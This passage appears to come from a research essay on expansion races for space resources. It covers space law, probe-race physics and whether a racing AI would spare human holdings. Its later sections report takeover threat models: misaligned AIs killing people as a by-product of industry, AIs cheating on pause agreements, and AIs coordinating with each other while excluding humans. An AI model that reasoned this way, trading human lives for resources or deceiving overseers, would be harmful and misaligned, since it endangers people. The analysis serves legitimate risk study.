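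The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States and seven other countries first signed in 2020, support the American view. They state that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. They also provide for safety zones, areas around a mine or base where others should coordinate with the operator to avoid harmful interference. These zones are supposed to be temporary, and signatories must still respect free access. Even so, a racer with enough working mines could keep rivals away from many of the best sites without claiming to own any of them.

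Stone argues that every step of building a Dyson swarm already has a legal precedent. Space probes orbit the Sun and run on sunlight, and Japan's Hayabusa2 and America's OSIRIS-REx brought back asteroid samples with little objection. He concludes that taking over the solar system this way is currently legal.

That goes too far, because the two missions returned less than 130 grams between them, and we can infer little from them about how governments would react to a company that dismantled Ceres. A racer that turns an entire asteroid into collectors has extracted resources in the American sense, but it has also left no celestial body for anyone else to access. A swarm that caught nearly all the Sun's light would be even harder to distinguish from appropriation by use. No court has drawn the line between extraction and appropriation.

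The treaty also relies on governments to restrain their own companies. A government would have the most influence over a company while the company still depended on it for launch licences, chips and electricity. An AI system that answered to no government, or a company whose colony no longer needed anything from Earth, would have little to fear from breaking the treaty unless other racers were strong enough to enforce it.

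## Does the lead at home decide who reaches the stars?

If two racers grow exponentially and one starts ten percent ahead on Earth, the leader's share of the total stays at 52.4 percent, even when they have divided the Sun between them. But in Sandberg's model of a race for the universe, the racer with more resources takes everything, so 52.4 percent of the Sun could be enough to win all the stars.

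### How resources become speed

A racer in the model has resources R, counted as mass. It makes a fraction f of them into probes, converts the rest completely into energy, and uses that energy to accelerate the probes. The energy available is (1 − f)Rc², where c is the speed of light. Accelerating the probes takes (γ − 1)fRc², where γ is a number that equals 1 at rest and grows without limit as the speed v approaches c. Setting the two equal gives

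γ = 1/f

v = c√(1 − f²)

A racer that turns 90 percent of its resources into probes can launch them at 44 percent of the speed of light. If it turns only 50 percent into probes, it can launch them at 87 percent, and if it turns only 10 percent, at 99.5 percent.

Suppose two racers start from the same place on the same day, one with 110 units of resources and the other with 100, and each builds probes with a total mass of 50 units. The smaller racer's probes travel at 86.6 percent of light speed and the larger one's at 89.1 percent. The larger racer can therefore send an identical probe to every target its rival has chosen and arrive first at each one, leaving the smaller racer with nothing. At a star 1,000 light years away, it arrives 32 years earlier.

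This result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that both racers have reached the limits of technology, so neither can surprise the other with a better engine, and that both can turn matter entirely into energy, which is far beyond current technology. It also assumes that each can see what the other launches and that claims are permanent. If a large fleet could seize a star that someone had already settled, arriving first would matter much less.

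### What the smaller racer can do

The smaller racer could give up most of its targets and send fewer, faster probes to the rest. If it halves its fleet to 25 units, its probes travel at 96.8 percent of light speed and beat the larger racer's. The larger racer can still win those targets by doing the same, but only if it knows which ones they are, and doing so leaves other targets open for a while. Secrecy is therefore valuable, and both sides have a reason to choose some targets at random.

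A racer could also try to run away. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that because the universe is expanding, a group could head for the edge of the reachable universe so fast that nobody could catch it once they worked out where it had gone. Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015), in *Outrunning the law*, conclude that competing groups would most likely either flee like this or expand in all directions to claim as much as possible. The possibility of escape encourages expansion, since the surest way to prevent an escape is to get everywhere first, so a dominant racer might settle most of the universe just to police it.

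The smaller racer can also gamble by launching probes that will probably fail on the way, hoping that a few get through, while the larger one uses its surplus to settle safer targets.

Finally, a racer can settle nearby places first and use the resources it finds there to go faster. In Sandberg's example, the larger racer starts with 80 percent of a solar system's resources and heads straight for a target 200 light years away. It travels at 83 percent of light speed and arrives after 240 years. Its rival can reach only 55 percent of light speed, so the same trip would take about 360 years. But if the rival first spreads through the space around home and then uses everything it has gathered for a direct trip, it can arrive after 214 years. To win, it has to gather for at least seven years but no more than 40.

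As Sandberg notes, the larger racer loses here only because it made a mistake, since it could have sent faster probes to the nearby places too. Two of the model's assumptions also favor its rival. The model spreads resources evenly through space, but there is no star within four light years of the Sun. It also lets the rival use new resources immediately. Sandberg mentions an earlier estimate that putting them to use would take about 40 years, which would more than wipe out the rival's 26-year win. Over thousands of light years, a 40-year delay would hardly matter, and gathering resources first would be a much better strategy.

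### What a day's head start is worth

The waiting condition says when a racer can afford to leave late. Suppose it could leave now at speed v₁, or wait for a time d and leave at a higher speed v₂. Over a distance L, waiting gets it there sooner if

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

For small gains in speed, the relative gain has to be larger than the delay divided by the travel time. A day's delay is noticeable on a four-year journey but negligible on a billion-year one.

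The table's middle column applies to probes that travel close to the speed of light. The last column shows how big a head start the larger of the two racers above, with 110 units, could give its rival, with 100, and still arrive at the same moment.

| Distance in light years | Relative speed gain that cancels a one-day head start | Head start that 10% more resources cancel |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (nearest star) | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 47 days |
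| 100,000 (roughly the width of the galaxy) | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,200 years |
| 1 billion | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 32 million years |

(The last row ignores the expansion of the universe.) A speed gain of 3 × 10⁻¹² is less than a millimetre per second. Being first therefore matters most for nearby stars. For distant galaxies, resources and technology matter far more, as long as extra resources still increase speed.

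If industry doubles once a year, a racer with a ten percent larger industrial base has a head start of 50 days. Suppose it keeps that head start until its first interstellar launch, but its rival's probes are one percent faster. At speeds close to that of light, the rival overtakes it after about 14 light years. The racer would therefore arrive first only at stars within that distance, which are roughly 40 of the galaxy's 250 billion or so.

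Forty stars could still be worth a lot to a racer that used them as a base for going further, but only if it exploited them before its rival took the stars beyond.

### Waiting for a faster ship

Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, studied the same choice for human space probes. The "incentive trap" is the risk that a faster probe launched later overtakes one launched today. Heller found that top vehicle speeds doubled about every 15 years from a steam locomotive in 1804 to the Voyager 1 probe in 2015. If that growth continued, launching later would mean arriving sooner for any journey longer than about 22 years. A racer that could reach Alpha Centauri in 100 years by launching today would arrive 55 years from now if it waited 33 years to launch.

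A trend that runs from locomotives to space probes is a weak basis for a forecast, and Heller doesn't claim that it will continue. But the rule works for any rate of progress. Waiting another year is worthwhile if a year's progress would shorten the journey by more than a year. If probe speeds doubled every year, waiting would mean arriving sooner for any journey longer than about 17 months. Even light takes longer than that to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so racers that improved this quickly would wait to launch until their probes could travel at close to the speed of light.

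Stuart Armstrong made the most extreme case for patience in an online essay about colonising the universe efficiently. A civilisation with no rivals loses only about one galaxy, out of billions, for each year it delays. Its probes travel for billions of years, so a small gain in speed adds up. Armstrong thought it would be worth waiting a million years to do the research needed to go 0.1 percent faster.

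Several readers objected that rivals wouldn't wait. Suppose one racer leaves today at 95 percent of light speed, and another leaves in a million years at 99 percent. The later probes overtake the earlier ones after about 23.5 million light years. The region within that distance is less than a hundred-millionth of the volume that probes can reach at 99 percent of light speed, so in theory the racer who waits gets to almost all of that volume first.

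But by the time the patient racer launches, the impatient one has had time to reach everything within 950,000 light years, including the whole Milky Way. The patient racer would be surrounded, and its rival could stop its probes from leaving or copy their design. The rival could also use the resources of a galaxy to do the research itself, then launch faster probes from much closer to the remaining targets. Armstrong's advice is good for someone who is alone or whose rivals have agreed to wait too.

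Sandberg suggests that rational competitors may all wait, even without an agreement, until they reach the limits of technology, since anything they launch earlier is likely to lose to something faster. If they all wait, the simple model applies and the smaller racer loses everything, so it has a strong reason to leave early in secret.

### Does a larger share of the Sun still matter?

In the simple model, any advantage in resources is enough to win, because more energy always means more speed. But the thin gas between the stars limits how fast a real probe can go, because it hits a fast probe like a beam of radiation and heats it. Sandberg calculates that a one-metre cube would heat to the melting point of iron at 99.7 percent of light speed, while a thin needle of the same length could reach 99.995 percent. On a journey across the galaxy, the needle would arrive about 330 years before the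 cube, however much spare energy the cube's owner had.

Dust is another problem. Once a probe is moving fast enough, hitting a single grain releases enough energy to break the bonds that hold the probe together. Heavier probes can survive larger grains, so a racer can spend extra resources on shielding, but the gains eventually become small.

A racer with only a share of the Sun's output could quickly collect the energy it needs. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that six hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to launch probes to every reachable galaxy. Their probes carry a 30-gram replicator and, in the case that requires the most energy, travel at 80 percent of light speed. A racer with 60 percent of the Sun's output would collect that much energy in 10 hours, and one with 40 percent would need 15. The larger share would therefore save five hours on a journey that could take up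 to billions of years.

This depends heavily on the assumed mass of 30 grams. At Armstrong and Sandberg's upper limit of 500 tonnes, the energy needed rises in proportion, to more than 11,000 years of the Sun's total output. The larger racer would be ready about 9,500 years before its rival. That is a very long head start in reaching nearby stars, but a rival travelling 0.001 percent faster could still catch up over a billion light years.

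If the probes are light, both racers would soon have all the energy they could use. The larger one couldn't go any faster, so it would no longer be certain to win. If their probes had exactly the same top speed, whoever launched first would win every target. But nobody could match the two fleets' speeds to within a millimetre per second, so tiny differences in design, route and luck would decide the distant targets. Sandberg compares extra probes in that situation to lottery tickets. The racer with 52.4 percent of the Sun could launch slightly more probes, and it would probably win about 52.4 percent of the distant galaxies instead of all.

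So resources taken on Earth could still affect who reaches the stars, but mostly indirectly. They might determine whether a racer gets any of the Sun's energy, or let it launch first towards the nearest stars. A slightly larger share of that energy is decisive only if probes are so heavy, or targets so numerous, that energy remains scarce.

### Burning the cosmic commons

Hanson argues that the frontier selects for the fastest colonists, which suggests that energy would remain scarce. In his model, colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, grow there, and then launch seeds towards other oases. Nobody can enforce property rights at an unclaimed oasis, so it goes to whoever arrives first. The speed of the frontier is the length of one hop divided by the time the colonists spend growing and travelling.

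If each colony at the frontier founds two new ones, some colonists could give up the second colony to expand faster, by leaving earlier or putting more resources into each seed. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until colonists have no extra colonies left to give up. Hanson finds that at a stable frontier, only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another colony. The colonists spend the rest of the resources they grew on reaching the next site.

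The race could waste enormous resources. If seeds face the same risk of destruction over every light year, halving that risk raises their chance of surviving the journey from one in a trillion to one in a million. Each hardier seed is then a million times as likely to survive, so colonists would be willing to spend up to a million times more resources on it. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns through the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks behind.

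One of his results supports the idea that racers should build up their base at home first. If early colonists behaved like those at the frontier, they wouldn't leave in earnest until growth at home had begun to slow. This makes sense because a seed doesn't grow during a four-year flight, while industry at home that doubles every year would grow sixteenfold.

Selection needs many rounds to work, and there may be very few. Armstrong and Sandberg would send probes directly to every reachable galaxy, and from there to nearly every star, so most colonies would be only two or three generations from home. Their main worry about such long flights is dust. If space contained ten times as many large grains as they assume, getting far beyond our group of galaxies would be difficult, and colonists might have to move in short hops, as Hanson describes.

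A simpler kind of selection could also occur without requiring generations. Olson (2014) argues in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* that most civilisations might choose not to expand, but those that do will end up with essentially all the resources. This explains why expanders would dominate, but it doesn't imply that they would have to waste most of what they reached.

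### Can patient colonists keep up?

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman argued that civilisations with goals beyond expansion would hardly need to sacrifice anything to keep up with those that only want to expand. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start colonising space at around the same time. One wants to fill the universe with people who lead rich and happy lives, and the other only wants to spread as fast as possible. The first can copy the second's strategy until it reaches the most distant galaxies, and only then start creating happy lives.

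Its probes would have to carry instructions about what to do at the end. Shulman guesses that these might take up a billionth of a probe's data storage. The rest of the probe weighs far more than its data, so the extra load might slow it down by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, the patient civilisation would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, or less than four days. An unlucky collision could easily delay it by more.

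In an infinite universe, even slightly faster colonists would eventually surround the slower ones and take nearly everything beyond them. But the reachable universe is finite, so the race ends while the gap between them is still negligible. Shulman also expects very little evolution along the way, since computers can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors far more reliably than living things can.

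He agrees that patient colonists would have to burn some resources to keep up. But he thinks they could stop once there was little left to claim, and would have no reason to burn the last galaxies they reached. Hanson accepted much of this in a comment. He said that patient colonists could keep a large share if they controlled a large part of the initial frontier and competed as hard as everyone else until they had fallen too far behind to affect the frontier. But he added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control.

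How much they would have to burn before then depends on what extra spending buys. In a toy model from a later online debate about Hanson's paper, two racers each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, which they divide in proportion to what each spends. Each does best by burning half of what it owns. They then split the second galaxy equally, as they would have if both had spent only the same token amount. If the prize were two galaxies, each would burn everything it owned.

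The toy model assumes that a racer can always gain a larger share by using more resources than its rival. If only speed mattered, physical limits would end this advantage fairly soon, since Sandberg finds that even reaching the maximum speed would use only a tiny part of the resources in the reachable universe. But each extra probe slightly improves a racer's chances, with no obvious point at which to stop. Racers who wanted the galaxies for some purpose other than spreading could all benefit by agreeing to send fewer probes, but a racer that valued spreading for its own sake would have no reason to agree.

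## What does it cost a racing agent to leave human holdings alone?

An agent with no rivals can't lose a race, so it has the least to gain from taking what humans hold. Soares and Yudkowsky expect it to take everything anyway, unless it cares about people. In 2023 Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI would use the biosphere and the Sun alike, because all that matters to it is whether the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to collect. Soares also gave a security reason. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and an AI might find it easier to take them apart than to protect all its infrastructure against the next one. (A commenter replied that even several superintelligent guards for every human would cost the AI almost nothing.)

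Yudkowsky calculates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that a complete Dyson swarm with a gap for Earth would lose 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it, and Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence likewise wouldn't give up the sunlight just because the loss is small.

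The comparison shows only that an AI would not have a reason to spare Earth just because it would lose little by doing so. Yudkowsky was answering people who thought that superintelligences would leave Earth alone just because the solar system is so large. If an AI did care about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

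People might not be able to pay for their sunlight through trade. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky accepts this but points out that the argument depends on both countries continuing to exist. It doesn't show that people could use Earth's sunlight to make anything worth more to an AI than what the AI could make with the same light. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work was often worth less than the hay they ate.

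Some AIs might not want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky replies that if a company's AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call that a failure and build another one. Eventually somebody would build an AI that wanted more.

### The price of a month

A racing agent that leaves human holdings alone loses more time than sunlight. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher replying to Soares in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, thinks that an AI developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill a lot of people as a by-product. He finds this more important and more plausible than a Dyson swarm blocking the light. He guesses that keeping Earth liveable would slow the AI down by "more like a month than a year". He puts the resources an AI could gain by killing humans at between one part in a billion and one part in a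 trillion.

Greenblatt reached similar figures in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. By his estimate, the AIs would give up well under a billionth of what they would eventually have.

We can check these figures against the rate at which galaxies move out of reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates that a signal sent today at the speed of light could eventually reach anything within 16.5 billion light years, a region with about 20 billion galaxies. (*The Expanding Universe* (2025), an astrophysics encyclopedia chapter, gives a matching boundary, at a redshift of about 1.8.) Each year the radius shrinks by about one light year, so the volume shrinks by about one part in five billion, or three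 galaxies. The region is smaller for slower probes, but it shrinks by almost the same proportion.

At that rate, a 30-day delay loses one part in 60 billion, well below Greenblatt's billionth. Christiano's range corresponds to delays from five years down to less than two days. Once an AI's probes are on their way, giving up the sunlight sacrifices much less than the delay. Ord notes that three galaxies a year is thousands of stars every second, so giving up the Sun altogether would lose no more than a millisecond's delay.

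The month is only a guess at what it would take to keep people alive, which demands less of an AI than leaving all human holdings alone. An AI could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. It could also scan their brains and run them as software, which Greenblatt thinks might take only a trillionth of its resources. Preserving Earth would take more than either, though he still expects it to take less than a billionth.

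A lone agent would lose very little even if the estimate of a month's delay is badly wrong. If leaving every human factory, mine and power station alone delayed it by five years, it would lose a billionth of the reachable universe. It would lose one part in 50 million after a century's delay, and about 0.02 percent after a million years. In *The precipice* (2020), Ord concludes that the yearly loss is no reason for humanity to rush desperately, because what matters is the loss relative to the whole. Making the probes faster by one part in five billion would make up for a year's delay.

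These numbers depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. Ord acknowledges that some evidence casts doubt on that model. If the expansion didn't accelerate, a lone agent would probably have even less reason to hurry.

A racing agent would have more reason to take human holdings if it were impatient. An agent that values everything ten percent less for each year of delay would lose nearly one percent of the value by waiting a month, which is hundreds of millions of times the share it would lose in galaxies. Greenblatt lists impatience as one reason an AI's slight concern for people might not save them. But he adds that an impatient AI would gain less from taking over and would be more willing to accept a deal.

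### Is a quarter of a galaxy too much to pay?

A month's delay means losing about a quarter of a galaxy, or tens of billions of stars. One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that calling this a tiny fraction hides how much it is. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending one percent of their fruit money on apples. Similarly, an AI that slightly prefers a universe with people in it might still prefer what it could build from the extra stars, and would then choose the stars every time. On this view, a small preference for people makes no difference unless the AI also values some variety.

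Greenblatt replied that, to him, a small motivation meant being willing to give up a billionth of the AI's resources for people even after it learned how much that was. He conceded that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged wouldn't do this, because it would have better uses for the matter people were using. But he doesn't think minds have to work that way. He suggests that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everybody on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

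The commenter answered that caring in proportion to wealth reasonably describes some human behaviour, and minds made up of many competing parts, but poorly describes systems trained by reinforcement learning. That may be right, but nobody has observed how an AI with access to galaxies makes such choices, and humans are a single example. We can use astronomy to work out how much an AI would lose by leaving human holdings alone, but not whether it would accept that loss.

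Christiano had made a similar point to Soares two years earlier. He argued that AIs would give up so little by sparing humans that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh any incidental gain in resources, so the real dispute is about whether AIs would have such a preference. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment, respecting gods they don't believe in and treating fictional characters well.

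Soares accepts that an AI might well care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expects it would then build an improved version of them, which he doesn't count as survival. He compares this to people who protect nature but also want to end the suffering of wild animals, and might greatly change nature in the process. The AI's small preference could also be for something else. The commenter who raised the galaxy objection suggested that an AI might want to make Earth beautiful, or cure cancer, in a way that killed everybody.

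Greenblatt has given rough personal estimates of these risks, assuming that misaligned AIs have taken over. He thought it about 85 percent likely that such AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and about 20 percent likely that a small motivation wouldn't be enough. Overall, he expected about half of all people to die and put the chance of human extinction at around 25 percent. Some of those deaths would come from the takeover itself. He originally thought it 25 percent likely that industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of humanity, but in a later comment he put the chance that it would kill more than half at perhaps 35 percent.

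One reason he gives for why a small motivation to spare people might fail is that several AIs could be in an industrial race and unable to coordinate. An AI that spared people could then lose a substantial share of what it would otherwise get.

### What changes with one rival

Christiano thinks that if humanity dies after an AI takeover, the most likely reason is conflict between powerful AIs. Going a few days faster adds almost nothing to the total these AIs can get, but it can greatly change each one's share.

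Take two racers of equal size that grow exponentially at the same rate. Eventually they will divide a shared pool of resources in proportion to their size. One of them stops growing for a time d to spare human holdings, while the other carries on. If the doubling time is T, the racer that paused ends up with a share of

1 / (1 + 2^(d/T))

| Doubling time | Final share after pausing alone for 30 days | Pause that costs one percentage point |
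|---|---|---|
| One year | 49% | 21 days |
| 30 days | 33% | 42 hours |
| One week | 5% | 10 hours |

If neither racer pauses, each gets half of the total. If only one pauses for 30 days, it loses nearly three percent of its half, even at a one-year doubling time. That is more than a billion times what a lone agent would lose by pausing. If both racers pause for 30 days, each still gets half, and the total shrinks by only one part in 60 billion.

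The effect of a delay, like that of any lead in time, depends on how fast industry is doubling at the end, when the racers divide the pool. A racer might pause while its industry doubles once a year and expect to lose one percentage point of its share. If technology then improves until industry doubles every week, the same pause leaves it with a share of five percent. It can't know this in advance, so a cautious racer would assume that any early delay could greatly reduce its share.

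By the same calculation, if industry doubles every week, a racer that is two days ahead gets 55 percent of the total. For that lead to give it two thirds, industry would have to double every two days. Christiano's claim is therefore too strong for most plausible growth rates if the racers only grow and divide what they find. But he was writing about AIs at war with each other, and in a war a small advantage in industry could decide who survives.

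How long the damage would last depends on what the racers are competing for. If each had a separate limit on its growth, a racer that paused would catch up later. But if the racer with more energy won all the distant galaxies, as in Sandberg's simplest model, a racer with 49 percent of the Sun's energy could get none of them.

Besides losing time, a racing agent that leaves human holdings alone could lose the use of them, and that loss doesn't depend on the doubling time. If a company with $1 trillion of industry took over a tenth of the rest of the world's $400 trillion, it would be 41 times as large as a rival that also started with $1 trillion and took nothing. If both then grew at the same rate, the rival would end up with just over two percent of their combined industry.

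Refusing to take human holdings might not help their owners, since a rival can take whatever the first racer leaves, and the rival's heat warms the whole planet. A racer that holds back alone could therefore lose most of its share without saving anyone. This makes the incentive to hold back much weaker than it would be if only the lost share mattered, at least for a racer whose only reason to hold back is that it wants people to survive.

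In his reply to Christiano, Soares said that he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage fairly easily. If he is right, the winner soon becomes a lone agent again, and to spare people it has to give up only one part in 60 billion of the resources it could have, instead of a large share. This would help people only if they and their environment survived the fight and the winner cared about them. Even a short contest would probably happen while industry was still on Earth, where human factories and power stations could help one side win. Christiano expects the danger to come mostly from the conflict, while Soares expects it to come mostly from a winner that is indifferent to people.

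### Could the racers agree to wait?

If both racers carry on at full speed, they also end up with half each. Two racers that don't care about people at all would therefore have no reason to agree on a pause, though an agreement is useful to racers that care a little.

At a 30-day doubling time, a racer that pauses alone gives up a third of everything it could have had, so it would pause only if it valued sparing people at least that much. If it could trust its rival to keep an agreement to pause, it would need to value sparing people at only one part in 60 billion of that total, or about 20 billion times less.

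But a racer that wants the agreement still does better by breaking it. With a 30-day doubling time, a racer that secretly works through the pause while the others stop raises its share from 50 to 67 percent if there are two racers, and from 10 to 18 percent if there are ten. Cheating becomes more tempting as the number of racers grows, because the cheat's share rises by a third with two racers and nearly doubles with ten. But each honest racer loses less when there are many, since a single cheat among ten reduces the others' shares only from 10 percent to 9.

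Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives two reasons why even perfectly rational parties can fail to reach an agreement that would benefit them all. They may have private information that they can't safely reveal, or they may be unable to commit to keeping their promises.

A pause in manufacturing would be much easier to verify than a pause in research. A large factory gives off heat and uses materials, so it would be hard to run one in secret on Earth for a month. But a racer could shut down its factories as agreed and spend the 30 days designing better machines. This could be worth more than the factories' lost output, since a small difference in growth rates outweighs a large difference in size over a long race. Any inspection would also have to be quick, because at a one-week doubling time, ten hours of undetected cheating gains a percentage point.

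Assadi illustrates the commitment problem with two countries that agree one of them has a 60 percent chance of winning a war. They could split the disputed resources 60/40 and avoid fighting, but the favoured country would then be stronger and could demand more. Racers would face the same problem at every stage, because a racer that agreed to fall slightly behind would have less power to enforce the next agreement.

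One remedy is for each party to deposit something valuable that it loses if it breaks its promise. Assadi mentions a proposal to use such deposits for environmental treaties. In a race, the deposit would have to be very large. A racer that had used a pause to double its size relative to its rival would have to give the rival a quarter of its industry to make the two level again. The deposit would also have to grow, because one equal to a racer's whole industry today would equal only about a thousandth of that racer's industry after ten doublings.

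The parties could instead jointly build a machine, known as a treaty bot, to enforce the agreement. Each would have to trust that the other hadn't hidden a flaw in it. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest, run with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, in which entrants wrote software for checking that an object was a real nuclear weapon. The software had to look sound to expert judges while secretly accepting fakes. The winning program would have approved an object with very little fissile material, so a country could have taken credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

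Some researchers expect advanced AIs to avoid such problems by showing each other their code. Assadi doubts this because a neural network's code may be about as hard to understand, even for the network itself, as a brain is for its owner. He also thinks it is too early to be confident that future technology will favour transparency over deception. Better inspection tools would help only if they improved faster than ways of fooling them.

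If agreements failed, a strong advantage for defence could still reduce the pressure on a racer. A racer that could keep what it had however large its rival became might accept a third of the total in return for sparing people. Assadi mentions the suggestion that the expansion of the universe will eventually give everyone this security by cutting groups of galaxies off from each other. That takes on the order of 100 billion years, which is too late to help anyone deciding whether to pause for a month. On Earth, a racer could fall far enough behind to lose everything well before it had anything it could defend.

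### Agreements that leave humans out

If AIs did become good at making agreements, the agreements might not include people. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another part of the online supplement to their book. Two AIs might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to show each other they were trustworthy, or jointly build a third AI to represent them both. Humans couldn't take part, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. The AIs could then respect each other's property without recognising people's ownership of most of Earth.

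One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought that rival groups of AIs would probably work together to disempower humans even while competing. European colonial powers constantly fought each other, but that didn't protect the people they colonised. Another commenter doubted that AIs would coordinate more easily with each other than with people, since the obstacles come from game theory and not from human weakness.

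Racers' ability to coordinate could either protect people or speed up their dispossession. Two racers that each cared a little about people could agree to spare human holdings, since the agreement would remove the pressure to take them before a rival did. Two that didn't care would still have no reason to spare the holdings and could agree to divide them. That would be safer for both racers than grabbing the holdings separately, because neither would fall behind.

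Salib and Goldstein (2026) look for that reason in law. They use game theory to argue that humans and AIs are probably in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, even though the conflict would greatly harm both. They propose letting AIs make contracts and own property, as companies already do, so that the two sides could both gain from peaceful trade. According to Assadi, the proposal assumes that AIs will want to buy human labour. If so, it would become weaker as machines learned to do everything people can do.

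### The fear of being next

An AI that had no use for human workers might still worry about the precedent it was setting. Davidson raises this problem for trading blocs in Forethought's essay on outgrowing the rest of the world. Suppose 100 people each control an equal part of the economy. If a majority can outgrow the rest, 51 of them could form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and the group could keep shrinking to 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2. If chance decided who was left out each time, each of the original 51 would have a four percent chance of being one of the last two. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer that nobody form the first bloc.

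Davidson gives four reasons why they might start anyway:

- They might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do.
- A shared ideology might hold the winning bloc together.
- AI-based technology might let its members make binding promises not to split again.
- The bloc might be a single country, whose government could prevent a split.

He finds the second and fourth especially convincing. If the bloc consists of AIs, the third may matter just as much, because the methods of mutual inspection that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would let its members trust one another while excluding humans. Being AIs could also give the members an obvious place to stop, as a shared ideology would.

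In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Assadi argues that the fear of being robbed next could protect people even after their labour had become worthless. The other American states could easily defeat Alaska, and they could change the law to seize its wealth of roughly $1 trillion. He thinks they hold back mainly because, after a seizure, nobody would feel their property was safe, and people would stop working and investing. AIs that owned property under the same legal system as humans would have the same reason not to rob them.

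Yudkowsky and Soares don't think AIs would conclude that an AI that takes human property might also take theirs. If you saw a farmer take eggs from a hen, you wouldn't conclude that the farmer might rob you next. An AI could reliably respect the property of other AIs and still take everything that humans owned.

There is some historical evidence for both sides. Assadi points out that conquerors usually left the people they defeated with some of their property, and that some Indian royal houses older than British rule kept their lands until 1948. When the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokee, other Native American nations had less reason to trust its offers, and the wars that followed were expensive. But American settlers still trusted each other's property rights after their government took Cherokee land. They treated the Cherokee as outsiders, much as Yudkowsky and Soares expect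 AIs to treat people.

Assadi accepts that his argument would fail in some circumstances. A single AI that quickly outgrew everyone else would have no partners to frighten by seizing human property. AIs might also settle on a rule that protected only AIs, or only agents with superhuman skill at coordination. He thinks the nineteenth-century British colonisation of Tasmania is the most plausible case in which taking everything was in the conquerors' interest. The two societies had vastly different technology, met suddenly and shared no legal system.

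He expects people to be safer if many different AIs join the economy gradually and work alongside humans in organisations. An AI that owned shares in a company with human shareholders couldn't easily attack human property without threatening its own. An expansion race would weaken this protection, because racers that no longer needed human partners could grow faster by cutting them out. They would also have less reason to avoid setting a bad example if they expected the race to end before anyone could copy them.

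## Does the pressure fade once resources in space are within reach?

Racers might lose interest in human holdings once they can get far more from space, but that access would come in three stages. A racer reaches space when it can run useful equipment there. Its industry in space becomes self-sufficient when it can keep growing without supplies from Earth. The crossover comes when that industry outgrows Earth's. Each stage removes a different reason for wanting what humans hold, and decades could pass between stages.

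### From reaching space to outgrowing Earth

Companies are close to running commercial data centres in orbit. Griessel (2026), in *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*, reports that satellite-based computing may arrive by 2027. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) describes the design of SpaceX's first such satellite, which runs on 150 kilowatts of solar power. SpaceX has proposed launching up to a million satellites, which would have up to 150 gigawatts in total if each had this much power. That is nearly three times what the world's data centres use now, but less than one percent of human energy use. Prospect's *why tech billionaires dream of servers in the sky* is more sceptical, because chips in orbit need heavy shielding from cosmic radiation and are difficult to cool.

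Even a million of these satellites couldn't build another one. Their owner would need less land and grid power on Earth, but more chips and more rockets. Reaching space this way therefore shifts the pressure from some human-held resources to others.

Self-sufficiency is much harder. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* sets two conditions for it: the industry needs no imports, and its machines are autonomous enough that people on Earth no longer have to control every one. A colony that makes its own chips but relies on thousands of remote operators still depends on Earth. The 2016 estimate for reaching self-sufficiency was two to four decades of steady funding. AI has improved greatly since then, so the wait for autonomous machines may be shorter, but somebody still has to build and test the factories.

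The crossover comes later still. Suppose that industry in space starts at a millionth of the size of Earth's and doubles every year, while Earth's stands still. A millionth of human energy use is about 19 megawatts, a little less than the fifth generation of lunar machines would use in the plan by Metzger and colleagues. After ten years, industry in space is still only a thousandth of Earth's. It draws level after

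log₂(10⁶) ≈ 20 years

and Earth's share of the total falls to one percent after

log₂(99 × 10⁶) ≈ 27 years.

Metzger and colleagues expect faster growth. They project that industry in space will triple every year, use more energy than the United States within 11 years, and be a million times larger 12 years after that.

Industry on Earth would probably keep growing too. If it doubles eight more times, to about the point where its heat seriously harms people, the crossover comes after 28 years instead of 20. The crossover date is the same however quickly Earth's industry completes those doublings, provided it finishes before the crossover. But if Earth's industry also doubles every year, it reaches that point after only eight years, and people then wait another 20 for industry in space to catch up.

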